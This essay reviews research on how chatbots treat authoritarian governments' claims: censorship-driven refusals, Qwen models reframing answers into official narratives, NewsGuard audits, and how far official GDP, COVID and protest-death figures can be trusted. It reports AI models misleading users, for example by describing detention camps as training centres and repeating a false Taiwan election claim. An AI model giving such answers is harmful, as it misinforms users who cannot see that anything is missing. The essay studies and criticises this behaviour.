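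To measure how common the difference is, Ahmed and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on 1,147 sensitive subjects, ten times each. The subjects included 500 people from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners. For comparison, the researchers also asked about 491 ordinary nouns.

To measure the difference, the researchers trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier then distinguished Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91 per cent accuracy. When the questions were in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly more answers resembling censored text in Simplified characters than in Traditional. But an answer can resemble censored text without being wrong. An article on festivals, for example, may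 look censored because it contains no politics.

The refusals don't fit the same explanation, because censorship should have caused more of them in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional. Across all seven models, there were 9,835 refusals in Traditional and 7,850 in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the gap, and without it the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias, which seems too loose a standard, especially because sexual subjects drew the most refusals. Their evidence on wording is better. All seven models date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones.

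Ahmed and colleagues also summarise a study by Urman and Makhortykh, who asked chatbots about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's chatbot followed known Russian information controls more closely when the question was in Russian, and it tended to give false information about Vladimir Putin's opponents. Some of the best-known opponents have gone to prison, and a Russian speaker who asks Google's chatbot why may get a worse answer than an English speaker.

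Chinese models may be shifting from refusing questions to answering them with the official narrative. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* covers four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that take images as well as text. Refusals fell from 9.0 per cent of answers in the first generation to 2.0 in the third, then rose to 4.6 in the fourth. The share of answers that advanced the official narrative rose with each generation, from 4.8 per cent to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0. One such answer described a detention facility as a "vocational skills education and training center", and another described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade.

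A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. The training-centre answer gives her no sign of this, and a keyword search for refusals would not find it.

The rise is steep, but four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically. The models also differ in size, from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the last has a new architecture. All of them are small, so Alibaba's largest models may behave differently.

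The percentages themselves depend on who judges the answers. Three human experts agreed only weakly on which ones advanced the official narrative. Compared with the experts' majority view on 200 answers, the AI judge was right about 86 per cent of the answers it flagged, but it flagged only 44 per cent of those the experts did. It flagged 10.9 per cent of all 21,708 answers in the study. If the same error rates held throughout, the experts would have flagged about

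10.9 × 0.86 / 0.44 ≈ 21 per cent.

This is a rough correction, because the 200 answers weren't a simple random sample. It does suggest that the published rates are too low.

When the prompt named a person or event in words, such as the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow, models advanced the official narrative in 36.5 per cent of answers and refused to answer in another 25.0 per cent. When the prompt showed a picture of the same subject, they advanced the narrative in only 9.8 per cent, perhaps partly because they sometimes did not recognise who or what was in the picture. The two non-Chinese models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, also advanced the official narrative, in 6.4 per cent of their answers in Chinese and 1.6 per cent of those in English.

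*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports no such effect of language. DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen were given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. A test of that size could easily miss a moderate difference. The chatbots were also full commercial services, whose filters may work the same way in every language. DeepSeek refused most often, but its refusals were clear. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of them misleading.

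Such answers can reach people who never chose a Chinese chatbot. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the e-reader maker Boox switched its AI assistant to a Chinese model. The assistant then denied the Uyghur genocide and blocked the phrase "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking nickname for Xi Jinping. After a public backlash, Boox went back to an assistant running on OpenAI's technology.

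### False claims from state media

Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots on ten claims from Chinese state media and other pro-China sources. The claims came from a list of known false claims kept by the company NewsGuard. In English, the chatbots repeated the claim in 40 per cent of answers, gave a non-answer in 20 per cent and debunked it in 40 per cent. The 60 per cent in the title includes both repetitions and non-answers. In Mandarin, the corresponding rates were 42, 25 and 33 per cent.

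Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, repeated a false claim that Taiwan was deliberately not notifying voters of a recall election in July 2025, and accused the authorities of political manipulation. Taiwan's election commission had already announced that notices would go out, so a model that deferred to the officials running the election would have answered correctly. But Chinese officials regard Taiwan as part of China, so a rule of deferring to officials would have to specify which government's officials to defer to.

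DeepSeek refused to discuss the recall and adopted the state's voice in the same answer. It described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and added that "we will not comment on specific local election affairs". An auditor who records only one behaviour per answer would miss either the refusal or the use of the state's voice.

NewsGuard's method tends to raise the failure rate. It usually puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. The published percentages fit this design, since

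5 chatbots × 10 claims × 3 prompts = 150 answers

and 37 of 150 is 24.67 per cent, the exact figure for non-answers in Mandarin. A chatbot that debunked every claim when asked neutrally, but went along with the other two prompts, would fail 67 per cent of the time. ThePrint, reporting on another NewsGuard audit, notes that DeepSeek, like other models, was most likely to repeat false claims when the prompt came from someone trying to spread them. Leading questions are worth testing because people ask them after reading something false. But the combined rate doesn't show how often an ordinary question gets a false answer.

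Ten claims are also very few. If all 150 answers were independent, the margin of error around 60 per cent would be

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 points either way. But a chatbot that has learned a false claim will tend to repeat it under all three prompts, and the other chatbots may have learned it from the same articles. If every answer about a claim succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent results, and the margin would be

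1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.30,

or 30 points. The true margin lies somewhere between. Neither figure allows for the way NewsGuard chose the claims, which weren't a random sample of what Chinese officials say.

In 2025, NewsGuard tested Western chatbots on only two of the ten claims. All ten debunked the first, and all except Meta AI debunked the second. A later audit was fairer because it tested Chinese and Western chatbots on the same ten claims (Mediaweek, *Study*, 2026). *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to answer, so the two groups may differ much less in how often they assert something false.

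Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese. The same caution applies here, because they counted non-responses as failures. In a separate test of mostly Western chatbots on ten pro-China claims, NewsGuard found worse results in Mandarin than in English and blamed the Mandarin-language websites the chatbots rely on. That explanation is plausible, given how much state text circulates in Chinese.

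Much less is known about claims from Russia and Iran. Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025) tested DeepSeek on 15 false claims of Chinese, Russian and Iranian origin, and found that it advanced Beijing's position 60 per cent of the time, including on subjects that have little to do with China. That figure doesn't show how often DeepSeek accepted the Russian or Iranian claims.

### Emergency decrees

None of these researchers asked a model to explain a real emergency decree. Lin and Sadeghi used a false claim that Taiwan had issued conscription orders and would punish resisters under martial law. *DeepSeek for healthcare* cites a simulated pandemic in which over 70 per cent of models recommended that authorities impose restrictions on movement unconditionally, but that experiment tested whether models would endorse an emergency measure, not whether they could describe one accurately.

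A test could start with decrees whose history is now well documented:

- In Myanmar in February 2021, the army declared a state of emergency and cited fraud in the previous November's election. The election commission had rejected the allegation. The army then replaced the commission, and the new members annulled the result.
- In Tunisia in July 2021, President Kais Saied cited an imminent danger and suspended parliament. The constitution gave a constitutional court a role in reviewing such measures, but Tunisia had never set that court up. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled against Saied's measures in 2022.
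- In El Salvador in March 2022, gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, suspended several rights for thirty days and then kept renewing the measure.
- In South Korea in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law against what he called anti-state forces. Parliament voted to lift it within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

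The researcher would ask the same questions about each decree: what it forbade, why the government issued it and whether it was lawful. She would ask them in English, in the country's main language and in an unrelated language. The influence of state text should be easier to see in Burmese than in Spanish, because many countries share Spanish. She should run every question with search on and off, to separate what the model learned in training from what it finds by searching. She should also vary the user's words, because a question about "the coup" in Myanmar may get a different answer from one about "the state of emergency".

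Coders would record whether each answer asserted the stated threat as fact, attributed it to the government, contradicted it or left it out. They would also check whether the answer gave the decree's terms correctly and mentioned court rulings and critics. Coders should agree more often on these narrow questions than on whether an answer "advances the official narrative". For El Salvador, a good answer would also explain that Bukele's allies had replaced the constitutional judges in 2021, so the lack of a ruling against the measure is weak evidence that it was constitutional.

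The score can't simply reward attribution, because the killings in El Salvador happened, while the election fraud in Myanmar never had adequate evidence behind it. One useful measure is therefore

discrimination = share asserting well-supported threats − share asserting unsupported threats.

A model that defers to governments would assert both well-supported and unsupported threats, and score 100 − 100 = 0. A model that attributes every official claim would assert neither, and score 0 − 0 = 0. A model that weighs the evidence well would score close to 100. A model that asserted 90 per cent of well-supported threats and 70 per cent of unsupported ones would score 20, which would suggest that the evidence had only a modest effect on its answers. Coders would have to exclude some decrees, including Tunisia's, because "imminent danger" is too vague to check.

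Asking three questions about each of twenty decrees, in three languages and with ten repetitions, would produce 1,800 answers per model. If the researcher had money for more, she should add decrees rather than repetitions, for the same reason that NewsGuard's ten claims are too few. She should also have questions ready for the next decree, because a model can already draw on plenty of reporting about Myanmar in 2021.

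### Telling deference from censorship

Many of the refusals by Chinese models look like state-imposed censorship. Chinese law requires providers to keep certain content out of their answers, and Pan and Xu cite the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive material. Some of the blocking happens outside the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* examines overt blocking built into the chatbot services, and Liu and colleagues counted these platform blocks as refusals. Refusals to help organise a pro-government rally also point to censorship, since such help wouldn't contradict any official.

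That evidence is still circumstantial. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models differed much less from the American ones on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes general caution or poor engineering an unlikely explanation. The version of ChatGLM they tested, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate. Nobody has compared two versions of one model that differ only in whether the rules applied.

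Deference to official sources is clear in only a few answers, such as the one that cast doubt on Wei Jingsheng's activism because no official source confirmed it. None of these studies tested for deference directly.

The hardest outputs to explain are those that repeat the state's wording or false claims. A Chinese model may call a camp a training centre because it learned the phrase from state text, because post-training taught it to, or because it retrieved an official page and relied on it. Post-training under Chinese rules is an unlikely cause in an American model, but the other two are possible. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, a third of the failures in English were non-answers and two-thirds were repeated false claims. Those claims could have any of these causes, or the chatbot could have repeated the premise of a leading question.

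Many of the refusals don't depend on which sources the model believes, so telling it to stop trusting ministries would do little about them. Removing the refusals wouldn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. A company could train a Chinese open-weight model to answer every question about Xinjiang and report a refusal rate of zero, but the model could still call the camps training centres.

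## How often authoritarian officials are wrong, and about what

The harm a model does by repeating officials depends on how often they are wrong. To measure that, researchers need to compare official claims with records that the officials didn't write. Such records exist for economic growth and epidemic deaths, but seldom for people whom the police shoot or jail, so the evidence about them consists mostly of individual cases.

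### Economic growth seen from space

As an economy grows, it usually gives off more light at night. VOA (2022) points to the Korean peninsula, where satellite images show the South brightly lit and the North mostly black. Governments calculate their own gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), but they can hardly fake what a satellite records. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the two. His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and he took each country's degree of freedom from an index by the American organisation Freedom House, according to Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*

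Martinez estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 per cent change in light, and asked whether it differs between regimes. This method doesn't assume that light measures GDP exactly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in democracies and 4 per cent more in autocracies. Then either GDP really grows more in autocracies for the same increase in light, or some of their reported growth didn't happen.

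He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that true growth of 2 per cent becomes 2.7 per cent in the official figures. The error builds up. Over the 21 years of growth between 1992 and 2013, the reported economy would end up too large by a factor of

1.027²¹ / 1.02²¹ ≈ 1.75 / 1.52 ≈ 1.15,

or about 15 per cent. A model that relied on these figures would be right that the economy had grown and wrong about how much. It would also go wrong when comparing systems of government. In the official figures, only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period were democracies, as Martinez told Harris School of Public Policy (2022), but after his adjustment ten were.

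A higher elasticity could have an innocent cause, such as a different mix of industries. Martinez found that the gap remained after he accounted for many differences between countries, and that it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), reporting on an earlier draft, said the gap was smaller in authoritarian countries with an elected legislature, a constitutional court or a central bank in charge of monetary policy, and larger before elections.

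His most useful result for a model is that autocracies mainly exaggerated public investment and government consumption, two components of GDP that nobody outside the government can verify. They avoided inflating their trade figures, presumably because their trading partners keep records of the same shipments. So the same government can report some parts of its GDP honestly and inflate others.

Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, criticise the general use of night lights as an economic measure, and several of their points apply to Martinez's study. The satellites that recorded his data passed over at earlier hours as they aged and their orbits drifted, which makes images from different years harder to compare. In one test, researchers lit dark wilderness with banks of 1,000-watt lamps, and a satellite detected the lamps on only half the nights. Light also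 tracks growth over time much less closely than it tracks differences between places. In the United States, for example, light has been falling while GDP has kept rising.

*Lost in Translation?* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025) adds that economists often misjudge how coarse the older satellite images are. Each reading covers about 25 square kilometres, compared with about half a square kilometre for the newer satellites. Martinez used the older images, though blurring matters less for a whole country than for a village.

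Random errors in the light data wouldn't make autocracies look dishonest unless the errors were different there, but a real difference in how countries grow might. Gibson and colleagues found that in China and Indonesia, the same increase in light goes with more GDP growth in big cities than elsewhere. An autocracy whose growth was concentrated in its cities could seem to exaggerate without anyone having lied. That explanation fits poorly with the honest trade figures, so the conclusion that autocracies exaggerate is more secure than the 35 per cent figure. That figure is also an average, so a model can't use it to correct one country's growth rate.

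A newer study suggests that institutions matter even among states with a similar past. Prabakaran and Ashyrov (2026) compared GDP with night lights in post-Communist countries from 1996 to 2020 in *Remote sensing the lie*. They found little systematic gap between the two in members of the European Union, but a marked gap elsewhere. An improvement of one standard deviation in a country's control of corruption was associated with a 32 per cent smaller gap on average. They don't claim that every gap is deliberate. Firms that hide their output from corrupt inspectors make GDP harder to estimate, and local officials may inflate their figures before the national statisticians see them.

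The chance of being caught seems to matter within countries too. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) finds that officials over-reported GDP less in cities where social media carried articles with specific economic data. Articles about GDP without such data showed no similar pattern. This correlation is consistent with officials exaggerating less when readers have numbers to compare with theirs.

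### Deaths from COVID-19

During the pandemic, autocracies reported fewer COVID-19 deaths than democracies. They may have controlled the disease better, or they may have been hiding deaths. Most studies took the lower numbers as a sign of better control, according to *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) tested this with *excess deaths*, the number of people who died of any cause minus the number expected from earlier years. If a country normally has 10,000 deaths in January and has 13,000 in January 2021, the excess is 3,000. If officials attribute only 500 deaths to COVID-19, 2,500 excess deaths remain to be explained.

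The main analysis covers 93 countries that published total deaths, from March 2020 to December 2021. Neumayer and Plümper scored each country's democracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and allowed for infections, age, vaccination, income, containment rules and the quality of public administration. A full step up the scale went with 4.47 more official COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people a month, but 10.66 fewer excess deaths. The change in the gap is the difference between the two:

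−10.66 − 4.47 = −15.13 deaths per 100,000 a month.

No country is at either end of the scale. The gap differed by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 a month between the most autocratic and the most democratic countries in the data.

Undercounted deaths may reflect weak record-keeping rather than deliberate concealment. A clinic without tests can't record a COVID-19 death, even if nobody wants to hide it. *Comparison of vaccination and booster rates and their impact on excess mortality* reports about 18 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021 but only about 6 million reported COVID-19 deaths, with the discrepancy mainly in poorer countries. The Niskanen Center reports a correlation of 0.69 between the accuracy of a country's death reports and its state capacity, meaning its government's ability to carry out its policies.

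Neumayer and Plümper's result held after they adjusted for the quality of administration, so weak record-keeping probably doesn't explain all of it. But they used a World Bank score that also covers the civil service's independence from political pressure, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect they were looking for. The score is also a poor measure of how many tests a clinic had, so some unintentional undercounting may remain. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, argue that the two explanations should be considered together, because honest reporting is most likely where a state is both democratic and capable. They too conclude that autocracies' low official tolls basically reflect under-reporting.

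The estimate is less certain for secretive states. When Neumayer and Plümper added countries without full death records, bringing the total to 158, the effect of democracy on the gap fell from 15.13 to 8.87. For the added countries, the World Health Organization had estimated excess deaths with a model that uses official COVID-19 deaths as one input, so a government that hid deaths could also lower the estimate of excess deaths.

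Neumayer and Plümper can't prove that governments deliberately under-reported Covid deaths, and they stress that not all autocracies under-report. Belarus is the only country whose figures they call fabricated. It never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021. Elsewhere, officials could keep the count low without inventing numbers by including only people who had tested positive or who had died in hospital. Such a figure can be accurate as defined and still mislead, so a model that quotes it should give the definition.

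Most of the records that exposed the undercount came from the governments themselves. Neumayer and Plümper found no sign that any state had falsified its total deaths, although Turkey stopped publishing them. According to the Cato Institute, totals are harder to fake because many separate registers record each death, and officials would have to coordinate a change to all of them.

### People killed or held by security forces

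When police shoot protesters, the ministry that announces the death toll may also command the police, control the morgue and run the investigation. Satellites can't detect the deaths, and a few hundred are hard to spot in a national death register. Researchers therefore can't calculate an error rate for each type of regime, which Neumayer and Plümper could do for COVID-19.

In July 2024, security forces in Bangladesh fired on student-led protests, and Sheikh Hasina's increasingly authoritarian government cut off the internet. On 28 July her home minister said 147 people had died. The news agency AFP had by then counted at least 205 deaths, using police and hospital sources, so the minister's figure left out at least 58 people, or 28 per cent of AFP's count. Some of his own officers evidently knew about more deaths than he reported. Hasina fled on 5 August, and the interim government let in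 United Nations investigators. They estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, and that security forces had shot most of them. This estimate can't be used to measure the minister's error, because it includes some very bloody days after he spoke.

Officials may also openly report how many people they killed but lie about the circumstances. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines had campaigned on a promise to kill drug dealers, so his police had little reason to hide that they had killed thousands, but they did have a reason to claim that the dead had fired first. In 2020 the UN human rights office examined 25 police operations that killed 45 people in the Manila area. Police had reported recovering guns with the same serial numbers from different victims in different places. Seven guns turned up at two or more scenes, and two of them at five.

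Filipinos had elected Duterte in a competitive vote, and other democracies have misreported killings too. In Colombia, soldiers murdered at least 6,402 people between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat, according to the country's special peace tribunal. Soldiers could earn rewards for combat kills, which inflated the army's count. After British soldiers shot dead 13 people in Derry on 30 January 1972, the army said its men had fired at gunmen and bombers. A public inquiry found in 2010 that none of those shot had posed a threat of death or serious injury.

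The United States has undercounted both deaths and detentions. A 2021 study in *The Lancet* estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people there between 1980 and 2018, and that the national death records missed about 17,100 of these deaths (56 per cent). Much of the undercount came from doctors and coroners not mentioning the police on death certificates, which can happen without orders from above. The Central Intelligence Agency maintained that it had held fewer than 100 people in its secret prisons, but in 2014 a Senate committee reviewed the agency's records and found at least 119.

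In all these democracies, courts, legislators, reporters or researchers could eventually publish a correction. That difference from authoritarian states matters over decades, but much less on the night of a shooting. A model that doubted only authoritarian governments would have repeated the British army's account of the Derry shootings.

### When official figures hold up

Authoritarian states also publish figures that damage them. Official Chinese statistics showed that Xinjiang, with about 1.5 per cent of China's population, accounted for about 21 per cent of its criminal arrests in 2017. People there were therefore arrested at about

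21 / 1.5 = 14 times the national rate.

In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee in Geneva that there were no re-education centres in Xinjiang. Yet the Chinese state's own arrest figures were among the best public evidence that something extraordinary was happening there, even though they don't count the people in the camps, who mostly faced no criminal charge.

One part of a government may also correct another. After floods in Zhengzhou in July 2021, investigators from China's central government found that local officials had concealed or delayed reporting 139 of the 380 people dead or missing. The central government had its own reason to blame the city, but the revised toll was higher and more credible than the first. In Sichuan, the names volunteers collected largely supported the official count of dead pupils.

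Warnings are often reliable because officials gain little from a false one. Cuba's one-party government, for example, has long had a good reputation for forecasting hurricanes and evacuating people. Official reassurance after an accident is less reliable. The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

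### Defaults by type of claim

The table below is an inference from these studies and cases; none of the researchers proposed it. The entries on economic figures have the strongest support. Those on decrees and appointments rest only on the state's incentive to announce them accurately, since people can't obey a decree or report to a new governor if the announcement is wrong.

| Type of claim | Motive to misstate | Chance of being caught | Sensible default |
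|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a decree | Low | High, because police and courts apply it in public | State the terms as fact and attribute the reasons |
| Appointments | Low | High, because the person takes up the post | State as fact |
| Weather and hazard warnings | Low for storms, high for accidents the state may have caused | High where foreign agencies take measurements | Pass on warnings at once; attribute an all-clear after an accident |
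| Economic figures | High for growth, lower for trade | Moderate, and often years later | Attribute, and give an outside estimate if there is one |
| Election results | High when the incumbent could lose | High if witnesses keep tally sheets, otherwise low | State who was declared the winner; attribute the vote counts until outsiders can check them |
| Protest deaths | High | Low during a blackout, higher later | Attribute, and treat the figure as a minimum |
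| Grounds for detention | High | Low where trials are closed | State the arrest and the charge as fact; attribute the allegation |

These defaults apply only until better evidence is available. Once Venezuela's tally sheets were available, for example, a model could contradict the official vote count instead of just attributing it. A good track record can also justify stating an official figure as fact, whatever the subject.

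A model can treat an official death toll as a minimum only when officials want it to look small, as they did in Iran. An army that is rewarded for killing guerrillas has a reason to inflate its count, so a model shouldn't treat that count as a minimum or as evidence that the dead were guerrillas.

The entry on detention separates the fact that someone was charged or convicted from the claim that they are guilty, which news reports often merge. Russia arrested the American reporter Evan Gershkovich in March 2023, charged him with espionage, and convicted him in a closed trial in July 2024. A model can state all of that as fact. The claim that he was a spy remained an allegation, and Russia never published evidence for it. "Russia jailed Gershkovich on a spying charge that he denied" is clearer than "Russia jailed Gershkovich for spying," which could imply that he was guilty.

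The table is complicated and leaves the model to classify each claim, which a defender of deference could object to. But its first two rows and most of the third already have the model defer to official sources, as she wants, and the last three mostly satisfy someone who would discount state-controlled sources. Both have to compromise when a single official announcement mixes several types of claim, because neither can accept or reject it as a whole.

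### When the official account is the only one

Attribution works best when the model can compare the official claim with other accounts. A government can prevent that by closing newspapers, expelling foreign reporters and cutting off the phones. The model then finds only the official account, and the absence of contradiction can look like agreement. That absence supports the official claim only if someone who knew the claim was false could safely have said so.

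Sometimes the surrounding facts are enough to judge the claim. Turkmenistan, which has no independent press, reported no COVID-19 cases during the pandemic, while all its neighbours had outbreaks. A government determined to report zero would do so whether or not people were ill, so by the likelihood-ratio reasoning its report is almost no evidence either way. That leaves the ordinary expectation that a highly contagious virus will cross a land border. After a visit in July 2020, the World Health Organization advised the country to act as if the virus were circulating. A model could have answered: "Turkmenistan has reported no cases. No independent observer has been able to check this, and the claim is very unlikely to be true because every neighbouring country has outbreaks."

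Often the model has no such expectation to rely on. If the interior ministry says that three people died in a closed town, the true number could be three or sixty. The answer should give the ministry's figure and explain why nobody has confirmed it: "The interior ministry says three people died. It has barred reporters from the town and cut the phone lines, and no hospital, witness or outside group has published another count. The true number may be higher, but there is no reliable way to tell." Just calling the figure "unconfirmed" is accurate but too weak, because people use that word for any early report, including one that a dozen reporters are busy checking. The model also shouldn't double the figure to allow for lying, because it has no basis for choosing a multiplier.

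The model should give that answer only if it has evidence of the restrictions. If its search found nothing else, it should say only that it found no independent account, because the search may have been poor or little may be online in the relevant language.

Missing figures can also be informative. Neumayer and Plümper report that Ariel Karlinsky, who tracks excess deaths, said Turkey had its total death figures but withheld them to avoid explaining the discrepancies. When a state stops publishing a long-running series, a model can tell the user. The stoppage is weak evidence about the missing number, since budget cuts or a reorganisation could also explain it, but the user may know the reason.

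Such an answer also needs a date. The UN's estimate for Bangladesh appeared in February 2025, six months after Hasina fled. A model whose training ended in July 2024 would have had only the minister's figure and the counts reporters had managed to make.

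## Who decides which governments and outlets are authoritarian

A model that gives more weight to Norway's interior ministry than to Belarus's needs some kind of list of authoritarian governments, even if nobody has written it down. Hungary, Turkey, Singapore and the United States are harder to classify than Norway or Belarus, and the people who make the list can't avoid taking sides on them. But they can apply the same tests everywhere, publish their evidence and correct their mistakes, and outsiders can check whether they do.

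A developer also has to choose between listing governments and listing outlets. Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor's labels to sort state media in web crawls. They classed all of the English-language state-media pages from South Africa and 85.5 per cent of those from Spain as controlled. Both countries hold competitive elections and have independent newspapers, so a list of authoritarian governments would probably include neither.

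### How the main ratings work

Marius Dragomir, a media researcher, started the database behind State Media Monitor in 2004. Besides the half-of-budget test for funding, his team asks whether the government owns most of an outlet or appoints most of its board on political grounds, and whether it controls what the journalists cover. The three answers give seven levels:

| Level | Mostly state-funded | State-run | Editorial line under state control |
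|---|---|---|---|
| State-Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captured Public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Captured Private | No | No | Yes |
| Independent State-Funded and State-Managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent State-Funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent State-Managed | No | Yes | No |
| Independent Public | No | No | No |

The third test, editorial control, is the hardest to apply. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *State Media Monitor Methodology*, the best evidence is a law or an official's public statement that gives the outlet a propaganda role. Press, academic and campaign-group reports come next, followed by interviews and, in some regions, analysis of what the outlet publishes. The label therefore describes who controls a newsroom, not how often its reports are true.

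The funding test is easier to apply, but it can reclassify an outlet whose journalism hasn't changed, as it did with Xinhua. State Media Monitor moved Taiwan's Central News Agency from one independent level to another in 2026 because the agency's accounts showed that 56.7 per cent of its income came from subsidies. A developer can avoid dropping Xinhua by treating the top three levels as one class, as Li and colleagues do, because a change in finances alone can't move an outlet under state editorial control out of that class.

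The Monitor has published an edition every year since 2021. The latest, *Global Study*, covers 588 outlets and organisations in 168 jurisdictions and classes 83.8 per cent as controlled or captured. The research centre that runs the Monitor asks readers for donations, and its methodology doesn't name its funders. Dragomir used to work for George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and Central European University, which Soros founded, once housed the database. A government that has campaigned against Soros, as Viktor Orbán's did in Hungary, will call the ratings partisan. These links are a reason to check the evidence behind a label, but they don't show that any label is wrong.

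The other main instruments rate countries. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a campaign group based in Paris, has published the World Press Freedom Index every year since 2002, as DW's *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism rises* (2026) notes. RSF sends a questionnaire to journalists, academics and human rights workers, and counts attacks on journalists. It then scores 180 countries from 0 to 100 on politics, law, economics, society and safety, and averages the five scores. RSF's money comes from public grants, foundations, donations and sales of photography books. India's government rejected the index in 2022, citing a very small sample and a method it called questionable and opaque. The complaint about the sample is reasonable, because RSF doesn't name its respondents and a few of them can change a country's rank by several places, though India also has an obvious interest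 in dismissing a poor ranking.

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, publishes new data each March. It asks several experts the same detailed questions about each country and uses a statistical model to adjust for experts who score more harshly than others. One of its measures sorts countries into four types. A *closed autocracy* has no multiparty elections for its chief executive or legislature. An *electoral autocracy* holds them, but they aren't free and fair. An *electoral democracy* holds free and fair elections, and a *liberal democracy* also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive and protect civil liberties. Swedish and European research funders and private foundations pay for most of the work.

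The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned expert ratings of democracy in 2024. They looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Experts might have become more pessimistic while the countries changed little. V-Dem's researchers replied that elected leaders now weaken democracy in ways that such counts miss. Both could be partly right, and a developer should expect some changes in the ratings to reflect changes in how experts judge countries, not changes in the countries themselves.

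Freedom House, in Washington, has rated countries every year since the early 1970s. Its analysts give each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and label it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. American government grants long supplied most of its income, a possible conflict of interest when it rates America's allies and rivals. Nils Steiner compared its scores with other indices in 2016 and found that they had favoured US allies, most clearly during the Cold War. The grants are no longer secure, and Freedom House writes that the funding cuts of 2025 had "severe and widespread effects" on groups that promote democracy.

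V-Dem and Freedom House usually agree about extreme cases but disagree about intermediate ones. Since 2021, V-Dem has classified India as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House has rated it Partly Free. A rule that discounted official statements from countries V-Dem calls autocracies would therefore apply to India, a country of 1.4 billion people, but one based on Freedom House's "Not Free" category would not.

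### Five outlets on three lists

Ratings of individual outlets differ too. The table compares State Media Monitor's labels with FDD's list of state-aligned media and the ratings Wikipedia's editors had agreed on by early 2025.

| Outlet | State Media Monitor | FDD | Wikipedia's editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera (Qatar) | State-Controlled | State-aligned | Generally reliable, with more doubts about the Arabic service |
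| Anadolu Agency (Turkey) | State-Controlled | State-aligned | No consensus in general; unreliable on controversial subjects and international politics |
| BBC (Britain) | Independent Public | Independent | Generally reliable |
| Voice of America (United States) | State-Controlled since 2025 | Not listed | Generally reliable |
| Xinhua (China) | State-Controlled until 2025, then moved on funding | State-aligned | Usable for official positions and routine facts; unreliable where the state has a motive for propaganda |

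Evaluators disagree partly because they assess different things. State Media Monitor and FDD assess who controls an outlet, and Wikipedia's editors assess whether an article can rely on it. AllSides, an American company, rates where an outlet stands between left and right. AllSides rated Anadolu "Center" in March 2026, while State Media Monitor's *Anadolu Agency* describes an editorial line directed by the government. Both could be correct, since an agency can follow Turkey's president faithfully without leaning towards either American party. A developer who took "Center" to mean "independent" would be seriously mistaken.

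The BBC shows why the Monitor needs its third test. The British government has powers over the BBC's appointments, funding and charter renewal. State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* treats these powers as pressures on the BBC's independence, but still rates the broadcaster at the most independent level.

Al Jazeera is the hardest of the five to classify. It says Qatar pays only part of its costs and doesn't control it. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* (2024) cites outside estimates that the state often covers more than 90 per cent of those costs, but Al Jazeera publishes no detailed accounts to check the estimates against. Al Jazeera's chairman belongs to Qatar's ruling family and also chairs the state's domestic media company. AllSides calls the network's status "more nuanced" than state control.

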